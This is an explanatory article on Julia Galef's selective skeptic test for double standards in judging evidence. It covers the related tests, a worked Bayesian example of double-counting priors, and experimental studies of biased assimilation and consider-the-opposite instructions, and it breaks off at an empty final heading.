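# The selective skeptic test: Julia Galef's check for double standards on evidence

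## The test, its origin and the four tests beside it

The selective skeptic test is a thought experiment for catching a double standard in how you judge evidence. The American writer Julia Galef set it out in *The Scout Mindset* (2021), a book about why people misjudge questions they care about. To run the test, you imagine that a study, a statistic or a piece of testimony had come out the other way, and ask how convincing you would then find it. If you reject a study that goes against your view but would have accepted it had it agreed with you, something besides its methods is affecting your judgment.

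Galef's own example comes from her research for the book, which argues that people should spend more of their time in "scout mindset", her name for wanting to see things as they are, and less in "soldier mindset", reasoning to defend what they already believe. She came across a study that purported to show that soldier mindset makes people more successful, checked its methodology and found plenty of flaws. Then, "somewhat grudgingly", as Quillette's *Five Lessons from Julia Galef’s ‘The Scout Mindset’* quotes her, she asked herself: "What if this study had claimed that soldier mindset makes people unsuccessful in life?" She realised that she would have been pleased and looked for a place to put it in her book. So she went back over the studies she had been planning to cite and dropped most of them.

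The flaws Galef found in the unwelcome study were real. Her mistake was accepting the welcome studies without examining them as closely.

*Outline of Galef's "Scout Mindset"*, a chapter-by-chapter summary, quotes the instruction from the book: "Imagine this evidence supported the other side." You then ask yourself how believable it would seem. The word "this" means that the study keeps its method, sample and source, and only the result changes. Other versions are looser. Quillette, for instance, describes asking whether a certain type of evidence or rhetorical strategy would persuade you if it served the opposite view. That is a reasonable question, but a person can accept surveys in general and still judge a particular survey unfairly. Galef was not the first to use the idea, since psychologists had given people nearly the same question in a 1984 experiment.

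### Motivated reasoning

Galef wants to catch motivated reasoning, which is reasoning steered by what one wants to be true, usually without noticing. She says that when we want a claim to be true, we ask "Can I believe this?" and look for an excuse to accept it, and when we don't, we ask "Must I believe this?" and look for an excuse to reject it. On the podcast World of DaaS, she credited the contrast between these questions to the psychologist Tom Gilovich. In her scheme, a scout asks only whether the claim is true.

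"Can I believe this?" is a much easier standard to meet than "Must I believe this?" Most claims have something to support them, so the answer to the first question is nearly always yes. The answer to the second is nearly always no, because most studies have some weakness. A person can apply this double standard all their life without inventing a flaw or a fact, since the unfairness lies in when they look for support and when for flaws.

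Galef opens the book with the Dreyfus affair, and she told the story at length on The Jordan Harbinger Show. In the 1890s, French army investigators looking for an officer who was passing secrets to Germany soon settled on Alfred Dreyfus, the only Jewish member of the general staff. Their in-house handwriting analyst said that Dreyfus's writing matched an incriminating memo. An outside analyst thought the match was poor, but the investigators discounted his opinion because he worked for the Bank of France, which employed many Jews. When they searched Dreyfus's home and found nothing, they concluded that he had hidden the evidence well. A court sentenced him to life imprisonment on Devil's Island.

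Galef thinks the investigators believed they were following the evidence and did not set out to frame an innocent man. Her example of a scout is Colonel Georges Picquart, who later took over the department, read the file and saw how weak the case was. Picquart was an antisemite himself and disliked Dreyfus, but he pursued the matter anyway and went to prison for it. Dreyfus was eventually freed.

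### Why Galef wanted tests and not only lessons

Galef has a degree in statistics from Columbia University and hosts the podcast *Rationally Speaking*. She quit a doctoral programme in economics, and in 2009 began a career helping people reason through hard questions in their work and private lives. In 2012 she co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that ran workshops on reasoning and decision-making. She first assumed that teaching people about cognitive biases and logical fallacies would make them reason better. She called that assumption naive in Clearer Thinking's *Scout and Soldier Mindsets* (2021), a podcast interview. Internet forums are full of people who can name fallacies but find them only in their opponents' arguments. She still thinks the knowledge is necessary, but she found that people lacked the motivation to apply it to their own reasoning.

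She cites survey evidence for a related point. Dan Kahan, a professor at Yale Law School, measured Americans' scientific knowledge and basic reasoning skill and asked whether they believed that humans were warming the climate. According to a passage of Galef's book quoted in *Book Review*, a long review on the discussion site The Motte, roughly 33 percent of both liberals and conservatives among the lowest scorers believed this. Among the highest scorers, close to 100 percent of liberals did, compared with 20 percent of conservatives.

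Galef concludes only that knowing a subject does not protect you from motivated reasoning about it, not that clever people are better at fooling themselves. In Mindscape's *Julia Galef on Openness, Bias, and Rationality*, an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, she offered a plainer explanation: people who know more science also tend to follow politics more closely, so they know better what their side is supposed to think. Kahan's survey did not measure whether people knew about biases, so it supports her claim about bias training only by analogy. Her more direct evidence is informal and comes from several years of watching other people and herself.

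The selective skeptic test appears in the book's fifth chapter, "Noticing Bias", where Galef discusses why even people who want to find their own biases have trouble doing so. Many people agree that they must have some biases, because everybody does, but they never find one in the argument they are having. Rereading your own reasoning doesn't help much, because motivated reasoning usually still makes sense the second time.

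Galef compares an unnoticed double standard to a magician's trick called "forcing". The magician wants you to end up with the left-hand card of two, and asks you to point to one. If you point to the left card, he says it is yours. If you point to the right card, he says he will take it away. You get the left card in both cases, and you feel that you chose it. You would spot the trick immediately if you could watch both versions side by side, but you only see one. In the same way, a voter who excuses a politician from her own party never sees how she would have judged an opponent for the same act. A thought experiment lets her imagine that other case.

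### The four other tests

The chapter contains five such thought experiments. In each, you change one feature of the situation that should not matter and check whether your judgement changes.

In the **double standard test**, you ask whether you are judging one person or group by a standard you would not apply to another. Galef's example dates from 2009, when Democrats were discussing whether to abolish the filibuster, the practice by which a minority of US senators can hold up a bill. One commenter, himself a Democrat, imagined that George W. Bush had used a similar tactic to get a war budget through. "I wouldn't like it one bit," he wrote. The test is meant to reveal partisanship in the broad sense of being lenient towards one's own people and severe towards everyone else.

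The two cases compared should differ only in the detail being swapped. Galef also writes that if you would forgive adultery more readily in a Democrat than in a Republican, you have a double standard. The reviewer on The Motte disagrees, arguing that a politician who campaigns on family values and then cheats is guilty of hypocrisy as well as adultery, and that it is fair to hold that against him. This seems right, but it is an objection to careless use of the test, which should compare him with a Democrat who also campaigned on family values.

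In the **outsider test**, you imagine that someone else has stepped into your position and ask what you would expect them to do. Galef suggests a variant in which you are the outsider, just teleported into your own body. Her book includes a well-known case from Intel. By 1985 Japanese competitors were beating the chipmaker in memory chips, the business it had been built on. Andy Grove recalls in his memoir *Only the Paranoid Survive* that he asked Gordon Moore, then the chief executive, what a new boss would do if the board threw the two of them out. "They would get us out of memories," Moore said. Grove asked why they shouldn't walk out of the door, come back in and do it themselves, and Intel moved to microprocessors.

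Grove and Moore already knew what the right decision was, but their history with the product held them back. A newcomer would have had no such history. In *Drop Your Intellectual Defenses*, the economist Arnold Kling suggests the same approach to a graduate degree that no longer seems worth finishing. The outsider needs to have no past decisions to defend, but doesn't need to be wise. Some summaries miss this and turn the outsider into a hero or a role model, as in "What would X do?"

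The **conformity test** is for views you may have picked up from somebody else. Galef starts with "Imagine this person told me that they no longer held this view," then asks whether she would still hold it and be comfortable defending it to them. She learned the lesson as a child from a cousin, Shoshana, whom she idolised. On a family camping trip, Shoshana played her a song and said it was her favourite. Galef said she thought it was her favourite too. Shoshana then told her it was actually her own least favourite, and that she had wanted to see whether Galef would copy her. Galef says Barack Obama did something similar as president. When an adviser agreed with him, he would sometimes pretend to have changed his mind and ask the adviser to explain why the original view was right, which was hard for anyone who had merely been agreeing with him.

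The **status quo bias test** checks whether you favor your present situation because you are already in it. If you are deciding whether to change jobs, move to another country or leave a partner, you imagine that you have already done it and that the new life is normal to you. You then ask whether you would choose to go back to your present situation. If you would not, Galef says, you prefer to stay less because of the situation's merits than because it is the one you are in.

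This test resembles an older one in philosophy. In *The Reversal Test*, a 2006 paper in the journal *Ethics*, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord considered people who think that raising human intelligence by medical means would be bad on the whole. Hardly anyone thinks that lowering it would be good. But someone who objects to a change in either direction is committed to saying that the present level is at or near the best one available, which would be quite a coincidence. Bostrom and Ord put the burden on that person to explain the coincidence. Without an explanation, we have reason to suspect status quo bias.

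There can be good explanations, an obvious one being the trouble of switching. This affects Galef's version too, since a person who would not move abroad, and would not move back after moving, may simply dislike moving house. Bostrom and Ord deal with this by adding a second thought experiment. A chemical in the water supply is about to lower everyone's intelligence, and a permanent treatment would offset the loss exactly. Most people would approve of the treatment. Years later the chemical is about to disappear, which will make everyone cleverer than they were at the start. If you would not undo the treatment then, even though undoing it would keep intelligence where it is, you will find it hard to maintain that higher intelligence was a bad idea.

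Galef's version is less demanding. It is meant for one person choosing between two options, while Bostrom and Ord's is meant for a debate about whether to change a quantity that could go up or down. In both, you stop treating the present state of affairs as the default and judge it against the alternatives.

### Is it only the double standard test again?

Mike Smith remarks in passing in Internet Infidels' *Review of The Scout Mindset* (2023) that the selective skeptic test seems to him to be a variation of the double standard test. He is clearly right about the form, since in both tests you switch the side that benefits, keep everything else the same, and check whether your standard changed. Galef herself isn't strict about the boundaries between the tests. On World of DaaS, she discussed the case of a politician from one's own party, then said the general idea was to notice how one's standards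 shift with one's motivations.

The double standard test concerns how we judge conduct, while the selective skeptic test concerns how we judge evidence. Galef keeps the two apart when she introduces the thought experiments. She asks whether you would judge a politician's actions differently if he belonged to the other party and, separately, whether you would think a study's methodology was sound if its conclusion supported your side.

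The Dreyfus case illustrates the difference between the double standard test and the selective skeptic test, because the investigators made the kind of error each is meant to catch. They held rumours about Dreyfus's character, including gambling and mistresses, against him. To catch that error, they needed to apply the double standard test and imagine the same rumours about a Catholic officer. They also dismissed the outside handwriting analyst's opinion because he worked for the Bank of France. Swapping Dreyfus for another officer would not have isolated that error, which an investigator could make even while judging the rumours fairly. They needed to apply the selective skeptic test and ask whether they would have objected to the analyst's employer if he had declared the handwriting a match.

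The two tests also differ in what can excuse an unequal verdict. If two politicians do the same thing in the same circumstances, their party is no reason to blame one more than the other. With evidence, the conclusion itself can be a reason to judge differently. A friend who reports seeing a coyote in the California hills deserves to be believed more readily than if she reported a polar bear there, although her eyesight and honesty are the same. So a person who fails the double standard test after a clean swap has usually been unfair, while a person who gives two different answers in the selective skeptic test may have been unfair or may have had good grounds to expect one result and not the other. Smith's label is accurate enough, but anyone who takes it to mean that the two tests can be read in the same way will wrongly judge some skeptics to be unfair.

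## How to run the test and read the answer

It is better to run the test on paper, because if you ask Galef's question only in your head, you can adjust both answers until they match. In an invented example, you work from home and like it, and you read that a company found that its customer support staff at home closed 10 percent fewer requests than those in the office.

1. Write down the claim and which answer you want. The claim is that people get less done at home, and you want it to be false.
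2. Describe the study without its result. One company followed 200 staff for three months, let them choose where to work, and counted the requests each person closed.
3. Flip the result and change nothing else. The staff at home now closed 10 percent more requests.
4. Write down how credible the flipped study seems, say out of ten, and the first objections that come to mind.
5. Compare this with your rating of the real study. Perhaps you gave the real study three, because staff chose where to work, and the flipped study seven, with no objections at all.
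6. Put all the objections into one list and apply the whole list to both versions.

In the last step, you check whether the gap has a good reason. Staff chose where to work, which counts equally against both versions, since slow workers may have preferred home in one and fast workers in the other. Other objections apply to only one version. If staff at home had to log requests by hand and sometimes forgot, the missing entries could explain the real result but would make the flipped result more impressive. You can fairly hold that error against the real study alone, provided you can say which way it shifts the numbers.

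### Correcting a gap

If you rate the same design differently for no good reason, at least one of your ratings is wrong. It is usually the higher one, because people who dislike a result tend to find real flaws.

*Publication Prejudices* (Mahoney, 1977) provides the best illustration of this. Mahoney asked 75 reviewers for a behaviourist journal to judge a short manuscript on whether rewarding children for an activity spoils their interest in it, which behaviourists mostly denied. Some reviewers received data that supported the behaviourist view, and others received the same methods with the curves relabelled so that the data contradicted it. Mahoney had accidentally left a mistake in the manuscript, which had eight children divided into groups of three. Only 25 percent of the reviewers with supportive data noticed the mistake, compared with 71 percent of those with contradictory data. The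 groups were small, about a dozen people each, but the difference is large.

If you welcome the real study's result, you lower its rating to reflect the objections you would have made to the opposite result. If the result is unwelcome, as in the home-working example, you still count the study's genuine flaws against it, and you go back over the studies you have already accepted, as Galef did with those for her book.

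Sometimes the unwelcome study deserves more trust. If you objected that one company can't stand for all companies, but you cite single-company studies on other questions, you don't really hold that objection, and it shouldn't count against this study. But having been unfair to a bad study is never a reason to raise its rating, because a fatal flaw still invalidates the study even if you enjoyed finding it.

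Small gaps between ratings mean little, because ratings of methods are noisy. Mahoney's reviewers expected their agreement about methodology to be 0.69, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but it was actually 0.03. One person's two ratings are probably more consistent than that, though a gap of one point out of ten still needs no explanation.

### When a surprising result deserves more doubt

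The main objection to the test is that an unexpected result should make you more suspicious of a study. Scott Alexander argues in Slate Star Codex's *Confirmation Bias As Misfire Of Normal Bayesian Reasoning* (2020), the source of the coyote and polar bear examples, that we should discount a report heavily when we have a strong prior against it. A prior is the probability you give a claim before seeing the new evidence.

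The psychologist Keith Stanovich makes the same point about science in Quillette's *The Bias That Divides Us* (2019). Scientists routinely judge how far to trust a source by how much its data differ from what they expected. Stanovich thinks this is rational for lay people too, as long as their prior belief is based on knowledge and not on a wish. People can also err by doubting too little. *Acceptance of anomalous research findings*, a paper on how readers judge surprising claims about treatments, reports that explaining why a treatment is implausible reduces belief in far-fetched results.

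A numerical example shows how much doubt is justified. Suppose your prior for a claim is 90 percent, and a study testing it has a 50 percent chance of being sound. A sound study reports the truth, and an unsound one reports either result at random.

Suppose there are 1,000 such studies, half of them sound, and each tests a different claim that you consider 90 percent likely to be true. Of the 500 sound studies, 450 report the result you expect and 50 report the opposite. The 500 unsound studies split evenly, 250 each way. So 700 studies report what you expect, and 450 of them (64 percent) are sound. Of the 300 that report the opposite, 50 (17 percent) are sound. You would be right to trust a study with an unexpected result much less, even though you know nothing worse about its design.

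Ignoring the unexpected result would be a mistake. A study of this kind will contradict the claim 25 percent of the time if the claim is true and 75 percent of the time if it is false. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable a result is in those two cases, is therefore 3 in either direction. The unexpected result should lower your odds from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, or your confidence from 90 percent to 75 percent.

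It is a mistake to lower the study's chance of being sound to 17 percent before updating, because this counts the prior twice, once to discredit the study and once as the starting point for the update. A study with a 17 percent chance of being sound would report against a false claim 58 percent of the time and against a true one 42 percent of the time. The ratio is 1.4, so belief in the claim falls only to about 87 percent.

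| | Expected result | Unexpected result |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the study is sound | 64% | 17% |
| Likelihood ratio | 3 for the claim | 3 against the claim |
| Correct belief, starting from 90% | 96% | 75% |
| Belief after counting the prior twice | 98% | 87% |

The 17 percent is the right answer if someone asks you whether the study was sound. But you worked it out from your prior and the result together, so you can't then feed it back in as if it were a fact about the design. (The ratio is the same in both directions here because unsound studies err equally often each way, and some real tests have two possible results that differ in force.)

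### The dispute over extra scrutiny

In 1979, the psychologists Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave 24 students who supported the death penalty and 24 who opposed it two invented studies, one finding that it deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. Both groups rated the study that agreed with their existing view as better, which is called biased assimilation, and both came away with more extreme views. *Biases in the Interpretation and Use of Research Results* (MacCoun, 1998) quotes the experimenters' view that the students' main failing was using the evidence to strengthen the belief that had justified their uneven ratings, rather than the uneven ratings themselves.

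That is the double counting in the example above, and it can push people's beliefs further apart. If someone who starts at 90 percent reads one study of each kind, the two results should cancel out and leave them at 90 percent. But if they count the prior twice, they finish at about 97 percent. An opponent who starts at 10 percent and makes the same mistake finishes at about 3 percent.

Lord, Ross and Lepper saw nothing wrong with giving more credence to studies that fit a well-founded belief. The philosopher Thomas Kelly rejects this defence in *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008). If you give less weight to evidence against what you already believe, your final opinion depends on which evidence you saw first, and the order of the evidence is no reason to believe anything. The person who counts the prior twice ends up 97.4 percent confident if the expected result comes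 first and 96.6 percent if it comes second. The correct calculation gives 90 percent in either order.

Lord and his colleagues disagree with Kelly less than it seems. They are right that the surprising study is more likely to be unsound, but as Kelly argues, that is no reason to give its result less weight.

Kelly is more lenient about scrutiny. He imagines Cebes, who is sure that human beings have no immortal soul, listening to Socrates argue that they do. If Cebes reasons that the argument must contain a flaw because its conclusion is false, he is usually being dogmatic. But if his disbelief makes him search harder and he finds that Socrates has used a word in two senses, his reason for rejecting the argument is as good as if a believer in the soul had found the flaw. Kelly compares this with the way scientists work much harder to explain anomalies than to find new explanations for results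 their theory already covers, which he doesn't think is unreasonable.

He allows exceptions to the rule against dismissing an argument because of its conclusion. Zeno's contemporaries were justified in thinking that his proofs that motion is impossible were flawed, even if they couldn't say how. The polar bear seems to be another exception, but most disputed studies are not.

Extra scrutiny still causes trouble as it accumulates. After some years, a person knows many flaws in the other side's studies and many rival explanations for their results, but few of either for their own side. Even if each rejection was fair, the collection is lopsided. Kelly compares this to hearing about a man only from someone who passes on the bad news and withholds the good. Your low opinion of him is reasonable until you learn that your informant has been selective, and then you have to adjust it. Kelly concludes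 that people who know about this tendency should be less confident of the beliefs that have probably benefited from it. The selective skeptic test can help you identify those beliefs.

Some people go further and won't change their minds until a lot of contrary evidence has accumulated. Papadamos and Gierasimczuk (2023), in *Cognitive Bias and Belief Revision*, model a learner who revises a belief only after receiving the same contrary information a set number of times. They prove that such a learner can find the truth in strictly fewer situations than an unbiased one. If each fact turns up only once, the stubborn learner may never change its mind. But all the information in their model is true, so the proof doesn't show how to treat a report that may be false.

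### What scientists' ratings can tell us

Koehler (1993) looked for the same unevenness in scientists who disagreed about extrasensory perception. The blog post *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013) describes the experiment. Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists (38 percent replied) and 131 skeptics (30 percent replied). Each respondent judged a version of an invented telepathy experiment. The versions differed in whether they found evidence of telepathy and whether they had good safeguards, such as proper randomisation and judges who didn't know the right answer. The scientists gave better ratings to experiments whose results agreed with their views. Skeptics did so more than parapsychologists, though the difference was only marginally significant.

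MacCoun summarises a companion experiment in which Koehler first instilled weak or strong beliefs about made-up issues. The people with strong beliefs showed the larger effect. MacCoun also notes Koehler's evidence that scientists believe research should be judged impersonally, so they were apparently not following a policy they would defend.

Rational doubt would produce much the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't prove bias. In the worked example, raising the prior from 90 to 99 percent widens the gap in soundness from 64 versus 17 percent to 66 versus 2 percent. A skeptic who is nearly certain that telepathy doesn't exist should find a positive experiment very hard to trust. Hahn and Harris (2014) critically examine the evidence for motivated reasoning in general by comparing what people do with what an ideal reasoner would do.

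Mahoney's results are harder to excuse. His reviewers rated the methodology separately, and they gave the same procedure an average of 4.2 out of 6 when the result was welcome and 2.4 when it was unwelcome. Prior beliefs about rewards also have no bearing on whether eight children can be divided evenly into groups of three.

The selective skeptic test should therefore compare judgements of the design, made before you consider the result. For each version, you rate how well the design would answer the question, using the description you wrote in step two, and leave aside how likely the finding is to be right. Your prior comes in once, after those ratings. If you rate the design equally in both versions and still doubt the real finding, you may be fair. MacCoun's condition for defensible bias is that people make its grounds explicit, so you should be able to say, "I thought this 90 percent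 likely, for these reasons, and the study has brought me down to 75."

### Hiding the result instead of imagining another

Anyone who already knows a study's result has to imagine not knowing it. Result-blind review removes that difficulty because reviewers judge the question and methods without seeing the findings. Journals now do this through registered reports, in which reviewers assess a study's plan before the researchers collect the data. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, analyse an early prototype that the parapsychologist Martin Johnson began in the mid-1970s at the *European Journal of Parapsychology*.

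Mahoney's experiment included a result-blind group, whose members rated the methodology at 3.4. This was between the pleased reviewers' 4.2 and the annoyed reviewers' 2.4, though the groups were too small to show that it really differed from 2.4. Only 36 percent of the result-blind group noticed the impossible number of children. They had one fewer chance to notice because they didn't see the results table, which listed 12 children instead of eight. Even so, they look more like the pleased reviewers than the annoyed ones.

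If that is right, hiding the result makes people even-handed without making them careful. Imagining that a welcome study had gone against you may have an advantage here, because it gives you a motive that a blind reviewer lacks to look for flaws. Hiding the result is still the better protection against a double standard, because nobody has to guess how they would have reacted. But ordinary readers can seldom do this, since they usually see the finding in the headline. A friend can hide the result for you by sending you the methods section first.

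### How the test goes wrong

The easiest mistake to make is flipping the result too vaguely. You should be able to state the flipped finding in one sentence, with the same measure and the same sample as the original. *Prior beliefs and the interpretation of scientific results* (Eidels, 2023) discusses a 2011 experiment by the psychologist Daryl Bem, in which 100 people guessed which of two curtains on a screen hid an erotic picture. They were right 53.1 percent of the time, and Bem took this as evidence that people can sense the future. The flipped result is a score of about 50 percent from the same laboratory and the same 100 people. A score of 46.9 percent would be just as strange as the original. Ten laboratories later repeated the experiment with 2,115 people and got 49.89 percent. A skeptic who imagines that replication as the flipped result is comparing a small study with a large one.

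Changing the source spoils the comparison too. Eidels imagines two scientists, Alex, who has spent years defending theory A, and Bea, who has spent years attacking it. Both publish experiments that support A. If they worked with equal rigour, their results should count equally, yet Bea's seem more compelling, and Eidels leaves open by how much. A flipped version of Alex's study should therefore still be by Alex. Even then, the flip turns a result that supports his position into one that undermines it, and that change belongs on the list of objections as a separate item. If your complaints about the real study are mostly about who wrote it and don't apply to the flipped one, you have probably changed the source.

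Some people run the test only against opponents. A pseudonymous neuroscience blogger argues in Discover that someone who examines only one side of a controversy may find real problems and still become, in effect, a partisan for the other side. You can spot this in your notes if you have tested only studies you dislike.

It is harder to tell whether someone else has failed the test, because you don't know their prior and can't see what they would have said about the opposite result. MacCoun notes that when two people judge the same evidence differently, you can't tell from the difference alone which of them is biased. He was surprised by surveys in which most tobacco-funded scientists acknowledged that smoking is addictive and causes lung cancer. A fairer check is to find two studies with similar designs and opposite results that the person has discussed publicly, and see whether they raised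 the same objections to both.

A final mistake is to treat a pass as proof of fairness. You are only predicting how you would react to the flipped study, and people judge their own bias poorly. You can also rate both versions equally and be wrong about both, and the test doesn't cover the studies you never read. "I would have said the same if it had gone the other way" is therefore a weak reason to believe someone, and it helps to see the objections they wrote down.

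## What experiments show about whether it works

The selective skeptic test is only worth running if people judge welcome and unwelcome evidence by different standards, and if imagining the opposite result reduces that difference. Psychologists have tested the first assumption many times. The most direct evidence for the second is an experiment from 1984.

### Rating the same studies differently

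Lord, Ross and Lepper screened 151 Stanford undergraduates for their 1979 death penalty experiment and chose the 48 whose views were strong and consistent. The students read about two invented studies, one comparing neighbouring states and the other tracking murder rates over time. For each study, they first read a card giving only the finding, then a fuller account with criticisms and replies. The experimenters varied which method went with which finding, so a real difference in quality between the methods can't explain the results.

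Students rated how well the researchers had conducted each study, on a scale from −8 to 8. Guess and Coppock repeated the procedure online with 118 people in 2014 (*Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, 2020).

| Average rating | Supporters, 1979 | Opponents, 1979 | Supporters, 2014 | Opponents, 2014 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study finding that the death penalty deters murder | 1.5 | −2.1 | 4.02 | −0.56 |
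| Study finding that it does not | −1.6 | −0.3 | 0.78 | 2.25 |

The online participants were more generous overall, but in both years each side gave the study it agreed with a clearly higher rating.

In the 1979 study, the double standard may have set in only after the students read the details. When they had seen only the bare findings, both groups said that each study had moved them in the direction of its result. Once they had read the methods and the criticisms, supporters said that even the unwelcome study had left them 0.7 points more in favour of the death penalty. You would expect this if they were asking "Must I believe this?" and the criticisms gave them a reason to say no. But the participants in 2014 didn't show the same openness to the bare findings, so the pattern may be peculiar to the 48 students in the 1979 study.

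People do the same with other subjects. Greitemeyer (2014), in *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, asked 662 university students whether violent video games make people more aggressive, then showed them summaries of two invented studies. On a scale from 1 to 7, believers gave the study that found an effect 4.71 and the study that found none 3.21. Skeptics gave them 3.36 and 4.15. The studies also differed in method, since the first was an experiment and the second was a survey that relied on teenagers' own reports, but both groups read the same summaries and ranked them in opposite orders.

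### Beliefs moved less than ratings

The 1979 finding that both sides became more extreme is much less reliable than the one about ratings, because the experimenters did not measure participants' views a second time. Supporters of the death penalty reported moving 1.5 points towards it, and opponents reported moving 1.7 points away from it.

Guess and Coppock asked people the same question and got the same kind of answer. But they point out that no replication comparing people's views before and after has found this polarisation. Greitemeyer measured both the change people reported and the change in their answers. Believers said they had become slightly more convinced that games cause aggression, yet their average answer fell from 2.42 to 2.02 on a scale from −5 to 5. Skeptics said they had become less convinced, but their average rose from −0.97 to −0.65. Some of this drift towards the middle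 is probably noise, since people who happen to give an extreme answer the first time tend to give a milder one the second time.

Guess and Coppock dealt with that problem by randomly varying how many studies on each side people read. Among people without extreme starting attitudes, belief in deterrence rose by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale for each study that found it, and fell by about as much for each study that found none. The estimates for people with extreme attitudes were noisier, but there was no clear sign that anyone's belief moved against the evidence.

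So people can call a study badly run and still let it change their views a little. Most people in experiments don't seem to do the double counting described earlier, which pushes opponents apart when they read mixed evidence. That means any one unfair rating matters less. It doesn't answer Kelly's worry about the effects of years of reading, which an hour-long experiment can't test.

### Wanting a result or expecting it

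A gap between ratings might come from what people want to be true or from what they already expect, and a gap that comes from expectations is sometimes rational. Dan Kahan, whose climate survey Galef cites, ran a 2013 experiment with colleagues that seems to come closer to testing the effect of motive, because the task had a right answer.

Dan Kahan's team showed Americans a small table of invented results and asked which conclusion it supported. Some people were told the table showed whether a skin cream helped a rash, and others were told the same numbers showed whether crime fell in cities that banned carrying concealed handguns. For half of each group, the team swapped the column headings so that the numbers supported the opposite conclusion. The raw counts suggested the wrong answer, so people had to compare proportions to get the right one. People who were good with numbers did better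 on the skin cream question whichever way the headings were arranged. On the handgun question, they did better mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Kahan's team concluded that skill with numbers makes partisans more biased.

Tappin, Pennycook and Rand argued in 2020 that designs like this often can't separate motive from expectation. An experimenter can randomly assign people to read welcome or unwelcome evidence, but not to a political side. Democrats and Republicans differ both in what they would like to be true about gun control and in what they have long believed about it. If a table seems to confirm what you already thought, you may stop checking it simply because nothing looks wrong.

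Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) ran the table task on five contentious issues with a large representative sample of Americans. People read the tables more accurately when the result suited their politics, even after the researchers accounted for prior beliefs, which is decent evidence that expectations don't fully explain the difference. But people who were better with numbers were more accurate whether or not they liked the result, so Kahan's more striking conclusion did not hold up.

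The dispute matters more for theories of bias than for people using the test. Someone who checks unwelcome tables harder because they look odd will miss the same errors in welcome tables as someone who does so out of partisanship, and Galef's question could reveal the uneven checking in both cases. But the dispute is a reason not to tell people who fail the test that they only believe what they want to believe.

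### The experiment with nearly Galef's question

Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, reran the death penalty experiment with two sets of instructions, which Stafford quotes in *How to overcome bias*. They told one group to be "as objective and unbiased as possible" and to think of themselves as judges or jurors weighing the evidence impartially. They told another group to ask at each step whether they would have given the same ratings "had exactly the same study produced results on the other side". This consider-the-opposite instruction is nearly Galef's question, but a little stricter, because it specifies that the study stays the same and required people to keep asking as they read.

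The people who tried to be fair showed the same bias as the students in 1979. According to Stafford, the people who considered the opposite "completely overcame" it, neither rating the study that supported their view higher nor becoming more extreme. The finding that they became no more extreme probably has the same weakness as the 1979 claim about polarisation, because the experimenters were repeating the earlier procedure.

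The paper's abstract makes a more modest claim than Stafford does. It reports that considering the opposite had a "greater corrective effect" than trying to be fair, so some bias may have remained. Lord and colleagues had 150 participants across two experiments, so each group was fairly small, and a modest difference is easy to miss in small groups.

Their second experiment was about first impressions. People checking a hunch about somebody's personality tend to look for signs that it is right, and considering the opposite reduced this tendency too. In both experiments, the researchers also tried to get the same effect without an explicit instruction, by using materials that made the opposite possibility more noticeable.

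Participants may have guessed what the experimenters wanted. But an instruction to be fair makes the experimenters' hopes at least as obvious, and it had no effect. Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, also note that the 1984 paper includes data against this explanation. I still expect careful readers to have some doubt, because "be fair" lets people decide what a fair rating is, while the other instruction nearly tells them that the two ratings should match.

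Stafford concludes that people already wanted the truth and only lacked a method. The experiment is consistent with this but doesn't establish it, because people who think they are being fair have no reason to change their ratings when told to be fair, whatever is driving those ratings.

Later research also finds that encouragement does little. In *Nudging accurate scientific communication* (2023), participants preferred to report results that confirmed their beliefs. Neither drawing their attention to the possibility of no effect nor asking them to imagine social pressure to be accurate made much difference. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, find only weak evidence that paying people reduces bias, but expecting to justify a decision to others does seem to help.

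The 1984 experiment is the only consider-the-opposite experiment that Axt and To describe when they discuss people who judge a study by its conclusion. The case for Galef's question therefore relies heavily on a single small experiment about one political issue. Because the studies in it were invented, it could show that people's ratings became more even, but not that their conclusions became more accurate.

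### Thinking up reasons for the opposite

In much of the other research on considering the opposite, people think of reasons why the opposite might be true. Researchers don't ask them how they would have rated the same study with the opposite result, so this work supports the selective skeptic test only indirectly.

The results are mostly encouraging. Axt and To describe experiments in which people showed less hindsight bias, the feeling of having known it all along, after explaining how a finding might replicate and how it might fail to. People were also less overconfident about trivia answers after listing reasons they might be wrong. In another experiment, people guessed quantities such as the weight of a grand piano, and got closer by averaging their own guess with the one they imagined someone who disagreed with them would make.

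Hirt and Markman found that considering an alternative can help even when it isn't the opposite. In one experiment, people explained why a taste for risk might make someone a better or worse firefighter. Their judgements were less lopsided when they also explained a second possible relationship, even if it was that risk-taking made no difference. This seems to have worked by prompting people to think of still more possibilities, but it helped only when they found the alternative plausible. If the same is true of the selective skeptic test, it will do least for people who are too sure of their view to imagine the flipped result as a real finding.

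Telling people to consider the opposite has had mixed results with anchoring, in which a number people have already seen pulls their later estimates towards it. In an experiment with 408 participants, reported in *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* (Wong, 2024), people saw a supplier's past score before they rated its recent work. Considering the opposite partly corrected the effect of a high past score, but not the effect of a low one.

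Asking for too many reasons can backfire. Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) had people read about a historical war and list ways it could have ended differently. People who had to list ten found it hard, and their hindsight bias grew, apparently because they took the difficulty as a sign that the actual outcome was bound to happen. Someone who struggles to find ten objections to a flipped study could likewise decide that the study must be sound. It is safer to write down the first few objections that come to mind and stop.

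Other methods sometimes do better. *Enhancing misinformation correction* (2024) looks at beliefs that persist after people learn that the information behind them was false. Giving people ready-made counterarguments, or warning them that such beliefs tend to persist, worked better than having them explain both possibilities in advance. The success of the warnings seems at odds with Galef's experience that teaching people about biases does little, though a warning about a particular piece of misinformation is easier to apply than a general lesson.

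Considering both sides doesn't always bring people closer to the truth. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 192 people hard questions and help from an AI model that was right 75 percent of the time. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, but not overall. If your starting point is right 75 percent of the time, considering the alternative can help only in the other 25 percent of cases, and can only hurt or make no difference in the rest.

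### Predicting your own reaction

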